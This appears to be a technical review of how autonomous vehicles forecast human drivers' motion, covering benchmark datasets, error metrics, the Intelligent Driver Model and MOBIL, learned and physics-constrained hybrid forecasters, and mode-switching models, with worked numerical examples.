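# Predicting how human drivers will move: learned and hybrid models over several seconds

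## What a driver forecast predicts and how its error is measured

Before an autonomous vehicle merges, turns across traffic or closes on the car ahead, it needs an estimate of where each nearby vehicle will be over the next few seconds. Engineers call this motion forecasting or trajectory prediction. A trajectory is a vehicle's positions, and often its speeds and headings, at successive moments. The planner, the part of the autonomous vehicle that chooses its path, uses the forecast. Researchers have built forecasters from hand-written formulas for following a car, from models that switch between a few driving modes such as following and changing lanes, and increasingly from neural networks trained on recorded traffic.

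*Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 driver models and puts them in a common notation. Each driver has a physical state (position, heading, speed) and an internal state (goals, habits, a mental picture of the surroundings). At every moment the driver observes the scene, updates the internal state and picks an action according to a policy, and the vehicle's mechanics turn that action into the next physical state. Motion prediction means inferring the future physical states of the surrounding vehicles from what the autonomous vehicle has observed so far. Engineers can model the mechanics well, but the internal state is harder to model because no sensor can observe it.

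### Inputs, outputs and horizon

The model in *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Deo and Trivedi, 2018) uses only the past three seconds of positions for the vehicle being forecast and its neighbours within 90 feet ahead or behind, in the same or adjacent lanes. The forecasting task that the driverless-taxi company Waymo published in 2021 provides more kinds of information. According to *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021), a forecaster receives one second of history, sampled ten times a second, with each road user's position, size, heading and velocity. It also receives a map of lane centres, lane boundaries, road edges, stop signs and crosswalks, and the state of the traffic lights.

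They also measured how much each addition to the model reduced its error, using a recurrent network (one that processes a sequence step by step and carries a memory forward). With only the vehicle's own history, the best of the network's six predictions was off by 2.63 m on average over eight seconds. Adding the map cut that error to 1.54 m, and adding a component for interactions between road users cut it to 1.36 m. Adding traffic light data reduced it by a further 0.02 m.

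The simplest output is a single path. Because a driver can do several different things from the same starting point, the Waymo task requires six paths per road user, each with a likelihood. *MotionLM* (2023) describes an interactive version of the task, in which the model must give six joint forecasts for a pair of road users. Each joint forecast contains one path for each road user, so that the two paths are compatible. Deo and Trivedi's model gives a full probability distribution, with a two-dimensional bell curve over position for each future time step and each of six manoeuvres.

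A forecast's prediction horizon is how far ahead it reaches, and the main public tests set it between 3 and 8 seconds. Longer figures usually include the observed history. For example, each 11-second scenario in *Argoverse 2* (2023) has five seconds of observation and six of forecast.

A planner needs a forecast of several seconds because stopping a vehicle can take that long. A vehicle at speed v that starts to brake after a delay τ and then slows at a steady rate b covers vτ + v²/2b before it stops. With a half-second delay, a gentle stop at 3 m/s² from 14 m/s (about 50 km/h) takes 5.2 seconds and 40 m, and a hard stop at 7 m/s² takes 2.5 seconds and 21 m. From 25 m/s (90 km/h), the gentle stop takes 8.8 seconds and 117 m, and the hard stop takes 4.1 seconds and 57 m. At that speed, a two-second forecast gives a planner about 50 m of warning of a stationary obstacle, which is too short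 for the hard stop. Ettinger and colleagues chose eight seconds because they consider long forecasts necessary for safe and human-like planning.

### The recordings

Researchers train models on recorded traffic and score their forecasts against the paths the drivers actually took. A few datasets recur throughout the field.

- NGSIM (Next Generation Simulation) is the oldest. The US Department of Transportation filmed it from tall buildings in 2005 and 2006, and forecasting studies mostly use its 90 minutes from two Californian freeways, I-80 and US-101, commonly with three seconds of history and a five-second horizon.
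- highD comes from a drone that Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *The highD Dataset*, hovered beside German highways at six sites around Cologne; it covers 110,000 vehicles in 16.5 hours and fixes no horizon, though the median vehicle stays in view for only 13.6 seconds.
- INTERACTION, by Zhan, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *INTERACTION Dataset*, covers some 40,000 vehicles at roundabouts, intersections and merges in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria, including near-collisions and one slight collision, and its usual horizon is three seconds.
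- *Argoverse* (2019) offers 324,557 five-second sequences from Miami and Pittsburgh, with two seconds observed and three to forecast.
- *Argoverse 2* offers 250,000 scenarios from six US cities, with a six-second horizon.
- The Waymo Open Motion Dataset has 574 hours from six US cities and an eight-second horizon, which *RetroMotion* (2025), a more recent forecaster, still uses.

Forecast errors measured on different datasets cannot be compared directly. Most cars are parked or moving at nearly constant velocity, so Argoverse includes vehicles from only 320 of 1,006 hours of driving, selected for turns, lane changes, intersections and dense traffic. Waymo's selection goes further and favours road users that do not hold a constant velocity or a straight path. NGSIM covers ordinary freeway traffic, but Krajewski and colleagues note that its raw tracks contain collisions that never happened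 and physically impossible accelerations, so even a perfect forecast of the true motion would have some measured error.

### The constant-velocity baseline

Forecasters are usually compared with a baseline that assumes a vehicle keeps its present speed and direction. Suppose a car at 25 m/s begins to brake at 3 m/s². After t seconds the baseline predicts that it has travelled 25t metres, but it has actually travelled 25t − 1.5t². The error is therefore 1.5t² metres, which quadruples when the forecast horizon doubles. It is 1.5 m after one second, 13.5 m after three and 37.5 m after five, when the car has travelled 87.5 m and slowed to 10 m/s.

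Average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between the forecast and the true path over all scored moments. Final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the end of the horizon. If we score the forecast for the braking car once a second for five seconds, the errors are 1.5, 6, 13.5, 24 and 37.5 m, so the ADE is 16.5 m and the FDE is 37.5 m.

The baseline does much better on ordinary freeway traffic. *Kinematic Single Vehicle Trajectory Prediction Baselines and Applications with the NGSIM Dataset* (Mercat, El Zoghby and colleagues, 2019) reports an FDE of 0.46 m at one second and 4.99 m at five for a version carefully fitted to NGSIM. On Argoverse the FDE is already 7.89 m at three seconds, and on Waymo the vehicle ADE over eight seconds is 11.0 m. Much of the gap comes from the selection of harder cases, but the baseline is also computed differently. The Argoverse version uses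 the mean velocity over the past two seconds, so its forecast for a car that has been braking starts at too high a speed.

### Averages, best guesses and likelihoods

Root mean square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared distance, so it gives large misses more weight. If nine forecasts are off by 1 m and one is off by 10 m, the mean error is 1.9 m and the RMSE is 3.3 m. At five seconds, Mercat and colleagues' baseline has a mean error of 4.99 m and an RMSE of 6.70 m, a sign that its misses are very uneven in size.

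Deo and Trivedi point out that RMSE can give a better score to a forecast that averages a driver's possible paths, even when the driver will not take the averaged path. For example, a driver about to overtake may be equally likely to pull out left or right, into lanes 3.7 m away. A forecast that the driver will pull out left is right half the time and 7.4 m off the other half, for a sideways RMSE of 5.2 m. A forecast that the driver will accelerate straight ahead, towards the car in front, is always 3.7 m off, so its RMSE is only 3.7 m.

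Min-of-K error avoids this by scoring only the best of K paths that the model predicts. Researchers write it as minADE or minFDE. In the overtaking case, predicting one path for each lane gives a sideways error of zero whichever way the driver goes. Definitions of minADE vary. Ettinger and colleagues use the path with the lowest ADE, whereas *Argoverse* uses the ADE of the path with the lowest FDE. For joint forecasts, the minimum is taken over whole forecasts, so the score cannot combine one car's path from the first forecast with the other car's path from the fourth.

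Negative log-likelihood (NLL) takes the forecast's stated probabilities into account. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the place where the vehicle actually went, and lower is better. For example, if the forecast of position along the lane is a bell curve and the car ends up 2 m from its centre, the NLL is 2.1 for a standard deviation of 2 m, 2.9 for 1 m and 3.2 for 10 m. NLL penalizes both overconfident and vague forecasts, which makes it sensitive to calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often things happen.

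A practical drawback of NLL is that its value depends on the units. For a position in two dimensions, switching from metres to feet adds about 2.4. Deo and Trivedi report 7.76 at five seconds for their constant-velocity baseline, and Mercat and colleagues report 4.44 for theirs, although the two baselines have almost the same RMSE. Mercat and colleagues suspect that Deo and Trivedi calculated their figure differently.

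### How scattered guesses lower the score

Min-of-K has its own weakness, because the score can improve without any new information about what the driver will do. Mercat and colleagues showed this by making six copies of the constant-velocity forecast and scaling the speed in each up or down by a fixed factor drawn from a spread of 10%. The miss rate in the table is the share of cases in which no forecast comes within 2 m of the true position.

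| Constant velocity on NGSIM | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast: RMSE (m) | 0.75 | 1.81 | 3.16 | 4.80 | 6.70 |
| One forecast: FDE (m) | 0.46 | 1.24 | 2.27 | 3.53 | 4.99 |
| Six forecasts: minFDE (m) | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.59 | 2.28 |
| One forecast: miss rate | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Six forecasts: miss rate | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
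| One forecast: NLL | 0.80 | 2.30 | 3.21 | 3.89 | 4.44 |
| Six forecasts: NLL | 2.45 | 3.35 | 4.12 | 4.81 | 5.39 |

The final error at five seconds falls by more than half. The miss rate drops to 30%, below the 44% of Deo and Trivedi's trained six-manoeuvre network. But the most likely of the six paths is slightly worse than the original forecast, at 5.14 m, and the NLL is worse at every horizon. Crude settings may explain some of this, since Mercat and colleagues think better estimates of the spread around each path would improve the NLL. Even so, minFDE can improve greatly without any better knowledge of drivers.

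*Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* (Thiede and Brahma, 2019) derives the distribution a model should draw its guesses from to minimize the expected distance between the truth and the nearest guess. With many guesses, this is roughly the square root of the true distribution, rescaled to sum to one. Where the true density is nine times higher in one place than in another, the best-scoring model makes it only three times higher, and a bell curve comes out about 40% too wide. Thiede and Brahma checked this by drawing 50,000 points from a bell curve and comparing each with the closest of 256 guesses from sharper and flatter versions of the curve. The square-root version had the lowest error. The result does not carry over exactly to benchmark forecasters, because the flattening is milder with few guesses and they choose their six paths deliberately,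 whereas the proof assumes random draws. Thiede and Brahma recommend reporting log-likelihood alongside min-of-K.

Ettinger and colleagues found the same drift in practice, with minADE improving as they allowed their model more guesses. Their alternative, mean average precision (mAP), ranks forecasts by the model's confidence, accepts one correct match per road user and penalises confident misses. It stopped improving at three guesses for horizons of three and five seconds, and at six guesses for eight seconds. A min-of-K figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing K. Waymo's baseline results list an error of 11.0 m for constant velocity and 1.34 m for the best recurrent network, but constant velocity had one guess and the network had six.

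### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

All the errors so far come from open-loop tests, which compare a forecast with a recording, so the forecast can't affect the traffic. In a closed-loop test, the model's output moves a vehicle in simulation, so each step changes what comes next. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic*, distinguish the two by feedback. A model run open-loop produces a fixed trajectory from its first observation, while one run closed-loop gets a new observation at every step.

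If a model places a merging car one metre too close to the car behind it, the open-loop error is one metre. In a closed-loop test, the simulated car occupies that position, the driver behind it brakes, and from then on the scene differs from the recording.

Some tests fall between open-loop and closed-loop, which causes confusion. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) turns Waymo recordings, which researchers have traditionally used open-loop, into starting points for closed-loop tests. One of its options for the surrounding traffic is to replay the recorded paths, so those cars do not react to the vehicle under test. Deo and Trivedi point out a related problem in an older comparison. The rival model's published figures came from driving one simulated vehicle among neighbours that followed their recorded paths, so the model had access to the neighbours' true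 motion during the seconds it was forecasting.

Lower forecasting error also does not always mean better driving. PDM-Closed won the 2023 nuPlan planning challenge while assuming that every neighbour holds a constant velocity for four seconds.

### Two meanings of "hybrid"

The literature uses "hybrid" for two unrelated ideas. One is the hybrid automaton, which combines discrete driving modes with continuous motion and specifies when the car switches modes. For example, one rule sets a car's acceleration in a following mode, and when a gap opens in the next lane, the car may switch to a lane-change mode with a different rule.

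Deo and Trivedi's network has part of this structure. It combines three sideways manoeuvres (keep lane, change left, change right) with two lengthwise ones (normal driving and braking), and forecasts continuous motion for each of the six combinations. They count a vehicle as braking if its average speed over the horizon is below 0.8 of its starting speed. The car that slows from 25 m/s at 3 m/s² averages 17.5 m/s over five seconds, or 0.7 of its starting speed, so it counts as braking. But each manoeuvre label covers the whole horizon, and the network has no rule for switching between manoeuvres partway.

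The other kind of hybrid is a rule-plus-learning model, in which people write part of the model by hand and fit the rest to data. Mercat and colleagues built one by keeping the standard equations of motion and using a recurrent network only to predict the change in acceleration at each step. The equations give the vehicle inertia, and an engineer can inspect or cap its speed and acceleration at any moment. At five seconds, the model's RMSE on NGSIM was 5.95 m, compared with 6.26 m for a plain recurrent network and 6.70 m for constant velocity. Distelzweig and colleagues use "hybrid" in this second sense for a planner that follows hand-written rules until all 15 of its candidate paths score zero, then switches to a learned policy. A model can be hybrid in both senses, for example when each driving mode is a hand-written formula with parameters fitted to recorded drivers.

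## Rule-based driver models with learned parameters

Traffic engineers were writing formulas for how people follow the car ahead long before anyone trained a neural network to drive. Models that combine rules with learning often use the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced it in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations* (2000) to reproduce jams on German freeways.

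### The Intelligent Driver Model

The IDM computes a driver's acceleration from their speed v, the gap s to the car ahead, and the closing speed Δv (own speed minus the leader's).

acceleration = a · [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + v·Δv / (2√(ab))

Five parameters describe the driver: the desired speed v₀, the desired time gap T, the minimum gap s₀ at a standstill, the maximum acceleration a and the comfortable braking rate b.

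The first two terms in the brackets give the acceleration on an open road, which falls from the full rate a at a standstill to zero at the desired speed. The fourth power keeps the acceleration high until the car is nearly up to speed, so at half the desired speed it is still 94% of a. The last term compares the desired gap d with the actual gap. The desired gap grows with speed, and grows further when the car is closing on its leader.

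A car is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind its leader and closing at 5 m/s. The driver has a desired speed of 30 m/s, a time gap of 1 s, a minimum gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². The desired gap is 2 + 25 + 25.5 = 52.5 m. The speed term is (25/30)⁴ = 0.48 and the gap term is (52.5/30)² = 3.06, so the acceleration is 3 × (1 − 0.48 − 3.06) = −7.6 m/s².

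That is emergency braking. If the leader holds its speed, steady braking of 0.45 m/s² would remove the 5 m/s difference before the gap shrank to 2 m. The closing speed accounts for most of the IDM's response, since without it the acceleration would be only −0.9 m/s². The car is also already closer than the 37.5 m gap at which this driver would settle behind a leader at a steady 25 m/s.

The strong response brings the situation back under control early when stopping in time requires braking harder than b. For a car approaching a stationary obstacle, the closing-speed part of the gap term is (v²/2s)²/b, where v²/2s is the constant deceleration that would stop the car exactly at the obstacle. The formula gives b when that deceleration equals b, and four times b when it is twice b. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, give the example of a car at 50 km/h when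 a traffic light turns amber 50 m ahead. The car first brakes at 3.6 m/s², and within two seconds has eased to roughly the comfortable 2 m/s². They call the model collision-free because of this strategy, but the guarantee assumes that a car can brake as hard as the formula requires.

Kesting and colleagues suggest parameter values for several kinds of driver. The last two columns of the table show the formula's results for these values, first for steady following at 20 m/s and then for the case above.

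| Driver | v₀ (km/h) | T (s) | s₀ (m) | a (m/s²) | b (m/s²) | Steady gap at 20 m/s | Acceleration in the case above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 120 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 34 m | −8.2 m/s² |
| Timid | 100 | 1.8 | 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 47 m | −13.5 m/s² |
| Aggressive | 140 | 1.0 | 1 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 22 m | −4.2 m/s² |

No ordinary car can brake at 13.5 m/s². A timid driver would have slowed much earlier and would not normally be in this position, but a forecaster that has mistaken an aggressive driver for a timid one will forecast braking this hard.

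### MOBIL, a rule for changing lanes

The IDM covers only movement along a lane. Its usual partner is MOBIL, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes", which uses the IDM's accelerations to decide whether a driver moves over. It has two conditions. The safety condition is that the car behind in the new lane must not have to brake harder than a limit, which Kesting and colleagues set at about 4 m/s². The incentive condition is

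own gain + p × (new follower's gain + old follower's gain) > threshold

where each gain is the driver's IDM acceleration after the change minus the acceleration before it. The politeness factor p runs from 0, for a driver who ignores everyone else, to 1, for a driver who counts others' gains and losses as heavily as their own.

Suppose a driver stuck behind a truck would gain 1.4 m/s² of acceleration by moving left, the car behind in the left lane would lose 1.8 m/s², and the car behind in the present lane would gain 0.4 m/s². The driver changes lanes if the total gain, with the other cars' changes weighted by p, exceeds a threshold of 0.1 m/s². The total is 1.4 m/s² for a selfish driver (p = 0) and 0.7 m/s² for a driver with p = 0.5, so both change lanes. It is 0 for a driver with p = 1, who stays.

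*An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) points out that the incentive condition also protects the driver who is changing lanes. A driver who moved into a short gap behind a slower car would have to brake, so the gain would be negative.

### One fit for everyone or one for each driver

Offline fitting pools recordings of many drivers and searches for the single set of parameters with the smallest error. It can use any amount of data, but the result describes an average driver. Online fitting updates the parameters for one driver as new observations arrive. A few seconds of driving contain little information, so online fitting suits formulas with few parameters.

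There is good evidence that drivers differ. *Twenty-Five Years of the Intelligent Driver Model* (2025) reports that Ossen and Hoogendoorn fitted the IDM to vehicles filmed from a helicopter and found marked differences between driver types. In *Agentic discovery of interpretable car-following law from multi-source trajectory data*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) fitted a range of car-following formulas, first with one set of parameters for each dataset and then with one for each recorded trajectory. They conclude that under some conditions the differences in parameters matter more for accuracy than the choice of formula.

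However, each of their fits is evaluated on the same trajectory it was fitted to, with the leader's recorded motion as an input. The error therefore measures how well a formula can describe a driver after the fact, which is easier than forecasting.

Fitted parameters also depend on the traffic. *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) concludes that they reflect the operating environment as well as the driver, so they do not cleanly measure individual preferences. A driver's behavior in a jam, for example, gives little evidence of how fast they would go on an empty road. When *Predicting highway lane-changing maneuvers* (2022) fitted IDM and MOBIL to highway lane changes, the time gap was about four times longer for drivers moving back to the slower lane than for drivers pulling out to overtake. Drivers' behavior also changes over time. In Kesting and colleagues'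 model, drivers who have been in congestion keep time gaps up to 1.8 times longer, with an adjustment time of about five minutes. This change is slow enough to ignore within a five-second forecast, but it can make parameters from earlier in the trip out of date.

### Learning each driver's parameters with a particle filter

The most detailed test of online fitting comes from Bhattacharyya, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Data-Driven Approach to Driver Modeling through Particle Filtering*. Their model adds random noise to the IDM because people do not always act the same way in the same situation. It draws the driver's acceleration from a bell curve centred on the IDM's value, and the width of the curve is another parameter to learn. In their highway experiments, the filter learns only this width and the desired speed. The other parameters, including the time gap and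 minimum gap, stay at default values.

The method keeps many guesses, called particles, for each driver. Each particle is a pair of values for desired speed and noise.

1. Spread the particles evenly over a grid, with steps of 0.5 m/s in desired speed and 0.1 in noise.
2. For each particle, calculate the IDM acceleration in the current scene and move the simulated car forward by one time step. The noise value sets the width of a bell curve around the new position.
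3. Compare this with where the real driver went. The particle's weight is the height of its bell curve at the true position.
4. Draw a new collection of particles at random in proportion to the weights, so that good guesses multiply and bad ones disappear.
5. Shift each particle by one grid step or none, at random, which stops the whole collection from collapsing onto one value.
6. Put the car at its true recorded position and repeat for the next time step.

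After the filter has processed every driver's recording, it pools all the particles and starts another pass from that pool.

A driver's parameters are hard to estimate from a single time step. On an open road at 15 m/s, with a maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², drivers with desired speeds of 20 m/s and 30 m/s differ in acceleration by 0.76 m/s², so their positions differ by 4 mm after a tenth of a second. Abassi, Bouazzouni and colleagues (2026) note in *NOVA* that raw NGSIM positions jitter by about 10 cm. Bhattacharyya and colleagues therefore smooth the recordings first, and their particle filter builds up its estimate over 50 steps. For a scene with 20 vehicles and five seconds of data, the filter took 30 seconds to converge on an eight-core processor. It would need to run six times faster to keep up in a moving car, which faster code or fewer particles might make possible.

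### Results on two freeways

Bhattacharyya and colleagues drew 15 scenarios at random from NGSIM and 15 from highD. In each, the model under test drove 20 vehicles for five seconds from their recorded starting positions. The table gives the RMSE in position after five seconds and the cumulative number of collisions.

| Model | NGSIM error (m) | highD error (m) | NGSIM collisions | highD collisions |
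|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM with particle filter | 5.90 | 8.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Constant speed | 6.24 | 2.42 | 113 | 0 |
| IDM, one offline fit | 7.34 | 35.13 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarially trained network | 10.42 | 13.63 | 53 | 15 |
| Constant acceleration of 1 m/s² | 12.64 | 11.01 | 119 | 27 |
| IDM with default parameters | 27.78 | 18.30 | 0 | 0 |

The adversarially trained network learned to drive by trying to fool a second network that tells simulated driving from real driving.

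On NGSIM, learning the IDM's parameters reduced its error from 27.78 m to 5.90 m. With the default parameters, which are the values in the worked case above, a car at 10 m/s with open road ahead gains about 13 m/s in five seconds. Every simulated car follows the same formula, so the leaders pull away too and the gaps stay open, which doesn't happen with real drivers in congested traffic.

The advantage over constant speed is much smaller, at 0.34 m, and each figure has a reported spread of about 2 m. The clearer gain on NGSIM is that cars following the IDM don't run into the traffic ahead, whereas cars holding their speed do. The study does not describe separate recordings for fitting and testing, so the 5.90 m may partly measure how well the model reproduces driving that the filter had already processed.

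On highD, the constant-speed model did best, with less than a third of the filtered model's error and no collisions. Traffic there flows freely, and most drivers keep doing roughly the same thing for five seconds. Any rule that reacts to the car ahead adds error when the real driver does not react.

Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that the fixed time gap and minimum gap may be to blame, though they did not test this. The formula supports this explanation. For two cars 20 m apart, both at 30 m/s, a time gap of 1 s and a minimum gap of 2 m give a desired gap of 32 m and a gap term of (32/20)² = 2.56. Even with an unlimited desired speed, the acceleration is 3 × (1 − 2.56) = −4.7 m/s². The filter can adjust only the desired speed and the noise, so it cannot represent a driver who is content to follow that closely. Kesting and colleagues mention that people on European freeways often keep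 very small time gaps.

The offline fit failed on highD for a different reason. Its desired speed was 17.8 m/s, which suits a congested freeway. With those parameters, a car that starts at 30 m/s on an empty road slows to about 21 m/s in five seconds and ends up about 31 m behind where it would have been at constant speed, which accounts for most of the 35 m error. A fitted rule is easy to interpret, and here the fault can be traced to one number, but when the traffic changes it can do far worse than simply assuming constant speed.

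For merging traffic, Bhattacharyya and colleagues used a version of the IDM with an extra cooperation parameter. When it is 0, a driver on the main road ignores a merging car until it crosses the merge point, and when it is 1, the driver slows to let the car in. They learned the parameters from 15 scenarios in the INTERACTION dataset, which included 87 vehicles. The filtered model had the lowest error of the four versions they tried and no collisions. Full cooperation also avoided collisions, but the simulated traffic slowed almost to a standstill.

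They then ran what they call a "driving Turing test". They showed 21 people ten videos each of merging traffic, some replayed from recordings and some generated by the model, and asked which were real. People were right 55.71% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 210 answers the difference could easily be chance. The test is good evidence that the simulated traffic looks natural, but it doesn't measure whether a forecast matches what a particular driver went on to do, because a simulated car can move in an ordinary way and still be in the wrong place.

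### Learning lane-change parameters

Jung, Senanayake and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Gray Box Model for Characterizing Driver Behavior*, extended the approach to MOBIL. They replaced its yes-or-no incentive condition with a lane-change probability that rises smoothly with the incentive, and kept the safety condition as a strict limit. They then learned four parameters per driver: desired speed, noise, politeness and how strongly the incentive affects that probability.

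They learn the parameters by expectation-maximization, which alternates between two steps. The first step calculates how probable each possible parameter value is at each moment in a driver's recording, given where the car went next. The second step averages those probabilities over the recording to get the new estimate. Each round raises the likelihood of the recorded data or leaves it unchanged.

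On a merging scenario from INTERACTION, learning the parameters with expectation-maximization gave an average displacement error of 1.62 m and a final displacement error of 4.37 m over five seconds. A particle filter on the same model gave similar errors of 1.53 m and 4.14 m, while default parameters gave 4.22 m and 10.04 m. Over ten seconds, the final error was about 17.5 m for both learned versions and 43.7 m for the defaults. Expectation-maximization needed less data. With only the first 50 points of each track, its average error over five seconds was 2.71 m, compared with 3.38 m for the particle filter. With 10 points, neither method was clearly better than the defaults.

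Jung and colleagues did not compare their model with a constant-speed baseline, which was the hardest to beat on the two freeways, so it's unclear how much of the improvement would remain. They also found that the noise that makes the model more human-like removes its guarantee against collisions. The default rules caused no collisions, while a small share of the simulated driving with learned parameters ended in one.

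### Putting the rule inside a neural network

Arbabi, Tavernini and colleagues (2022), in *Learning an Interpretable Model for Driver Behavior Prediction with Inductive Biases*, trained a neural network to recognise the driver's type from three seconds of motion and output the five IDM parameters directly, whereas a particle filter starts with no information about how timid and aggressive drivers behave. The IDM parameters have upper and lower limits taken from the most aggressive and most timid drivers, and the network cannot produce braking harder than 6 m/s².

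For a driver approaching an on-ramp, the model calculates two IDM accelerations, one for following the car ahead and one for following the merging car. The network blends the two with weights that represent the driver's attention. It updates the weights at every step of the forecast but keeps the five driver parameters fixed. It draws those parameters from a learned distribution, so it can produce several possible futures for the same driver.

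Because the IDM is smooth almost everywhere, training can propagate an error in the final position back through every simulated step to the parameters that caused it. The network therefore learns from whole five-second rollouts rather than single actions.

Arbabi and colleagues tested a network with a built-in driving rule and learned parameters on 2,100 simulated runs, and 0.9% of them led to a collision. A similar network that also trained on rollouts, but output accelerations directly, had collisions in 2.4%. Three networks trained to predict one step at a time had collisions in 6.3% to 10.5%, partly because their small errors compound. The first two networks had similar position and speed errors, so the built-in rule mainly improved safety.

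This test strongly favoured the IDM because the simulated drivers in both training and testing followed the IDM and MOBIL. The network had the correct formula built in and only had to learn its parameter values. Real drivers follow no such formula, and Arbabi and colleagues leave open how much of the gain would carry over to recorded traffic.

A physics-informed loss is a looser way to use the rule. The network can output any acceleration, but the training loss penalises it for deviating from the IDM as well as from the data. Nothing enforces the rule once training ends. Abassi and colleagues point out that this approach needs an already calibrated IDM. If the calibration suits the wrong traffic, as the offline fit did on highD, the penalty pushes the network towards the wrong behaviour.

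### Networks that can only produce drivable paths

Other researchers drop the rule about how people drive and keep only the mechanics of how cars move, as Mercat and colleagues did on NGSIM. A network that outputs positions directly can produce a path with a sideways jump that no car could follow. The network in *Hybrid Machine Learning Model with a Constrained Action Space for Trajectory Prediction* (Fertig, Balasubramanian and Botsch, 2025) instead outputs an acceleration and a turning rate for each moment, and fixed motion equations turn these into a path.

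They tested this on Argoverse with one forecast per vehicle over three seconds. Without the motion equations, their network had an ADE of 2.20 m and an FDE of 5.75 m. With them, the errors fell to 1.67 m and 3.71 m. A version that forecasts one second at a time and feeds each forecast back in as input did slightly better, at 1.60 m and 3.65 m. All three beat the constant-velocity baseline, whose FDE is nearly 8 m.

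The motion equations alone do not make the forecast realistic. When Fertig and colleagues trained the network only on path error, some of its predicted accelerations reached 138 m/s², about fourteen times gravitational acceleration, even though the paths were close to the recorded ones. After they added a penalty for accelerations outside the physical limits, the predicted accelerations ranged from −1.2 to 5.4 m/s². As they write it, the penalty counts violations, which gives gradient-based training no slope to follow, so it's unclear exactly how it affects the network.

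The motion equations rule out impossible paths, but they still allow a smooth path that hits the vehicle ahead, because they assume nothing about the driver. The Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) assumes that drivers avoid collisions.

### Searching for a better formula

If the data can set the parameters, it can also help choose the formula. Symbolic regression searches through many combinations of simple mathematical terms for the one that fits best. Abassi and colleagues ran such a search, NOVA, on 4.8 million moments of NGSIM driving from 3,060 drivers. It started from basic quantities such as speed and gap and tested over 10,000 candidate structures. The best two-term formula was

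acceleration = −0.468 + 1.266 · tanh(leader's speed − own speed) + 0.194 · (gap / own speed)

The tanh function levels off, so drivers in this formula respond to a small speed difference almost as strongly as to a large one. The formula predicts a smoothed acceleration 0.8 seconds ahead and explains about 29% of the variation in that acceleration. The calibrated IDM scored −68% on the same measure, so it did worse than always predicting the average. Three of its five parameters ended up at the edge of the allowed range, which Abassi and colleagues take as a sign that IDM's formula is wrong for this data.

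Xu and colleagues had an AI agent propose and revise car-following formulas, using NGSIM, highD and a third dataset. Like the IDM, the resulting formula has five parameters, and its response to closing speed grows as the gap shrinks. On three other datasets, when they fitted each trajectory separately, its error in the gap was 8% to 22% lower than that of the best competing formula.

These formulas give very different results for the car from the start of this section, which is travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind its leader and closing at 5 m/s. The table shows the result of each formula with its published parameters.

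| Formula and source of parameters | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| IDM, default parameters | −7.6 m/s² |
| IDM, fitted to Shanghai drivers | −10.3 m/s² |
| Xu and colleagues' formula, fitted to Shanghai drivers | −3.8 m/s² |
| Xu and colleagues' formula, fitted to Waymo recordings | −6.8 m/s² |
| NOVA's two-term formula, fitted to NGSIM | −1.5 m/s² |

Changing the dataset nearly doubles the braking in one formula, and changing the formula for the same Shanghai drivers nearly triples it. NOVA's formula comes closest to the braking the situation requires, but half of its training data is from traffic below 7.7 m/s, so 25 m/s is far from typical of that data. The formula's braking also never exceeds 1.7 m/s².

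That limit matters in a rollout. Abassi and colleagues simulated 100 drivers who were not used in the search. Each simulation ran for up to 30 seconds, with the driver behind a leader that followed its recorded path. The two-term formula crashed in 3.5% of runs and the IDM in 0.01%, but after ten seconds the two-term formula's speed was off by 4.6 m/s and the IDM's by 6.3 m/s.

A more complex version of NOVA's formula fitted the recorded accelerations slightly better but drove much worse in simulation, crashing in 44.5% of runs. Abassi and colleagues blame the 0.8-second shift in the target, but the two-term formula has the same target. A more likely cause is the added time-to-collision term, which raises the predicted acceleration by 1.7 m/s² half a second before impact, when it should lower it. A safety override that forces braking when the time to collision falls below 1.5 seconds cut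 the crash rate to 2.5%.

They also searched for a lane-change formula and compared it with MOBIL on 502 drivers whose data the search had not used. The task was to predict whether a driver would move left, move right or stay, and the score was the average accuracy over the three choices, so guessing gives 33%. MOBIL scored 37.6% and the new formula 67.4%. Most of the new formula's errors were missed lane changes, since it caught 60% of moves to the left and 46% of moves to the right. Each label covers only the next half-second, so the score does not show whether the formula could predict a lane change several seconds ahead.

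## Models that switch between driving modes

An autonomous vehicle has to infer from another car's motion whether its driver is following or changing lanes. Pentland and Liu (1999), in *Modeling and Prediction of Human Behavior*, proposed describing human behaviour as a set of simple motion models linked by a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on the present one. They reported 95% accuracy at predicting drivers' next actions from their first preparatory movements.

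To forecast another car's motion with a mode-switching model, an observer first estimates which driving mode the driver is in, then runs that mode's motion rule forward. Each rule can be simple because it covers only one kind of driving.

### Inferring the mode from movement

Suppose the probability that a driver is changing lanes is 0.10, or odds of 1 to 9. An observer then sees the car drift sideways, which is four times as likely during a lane change as during lane keeping. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by four, giving 4 to 9, or a probability of 0.31. A second drift raises the odds to 16 to 9 (0.64), and a third raises them to 64 to 9 (0.88).

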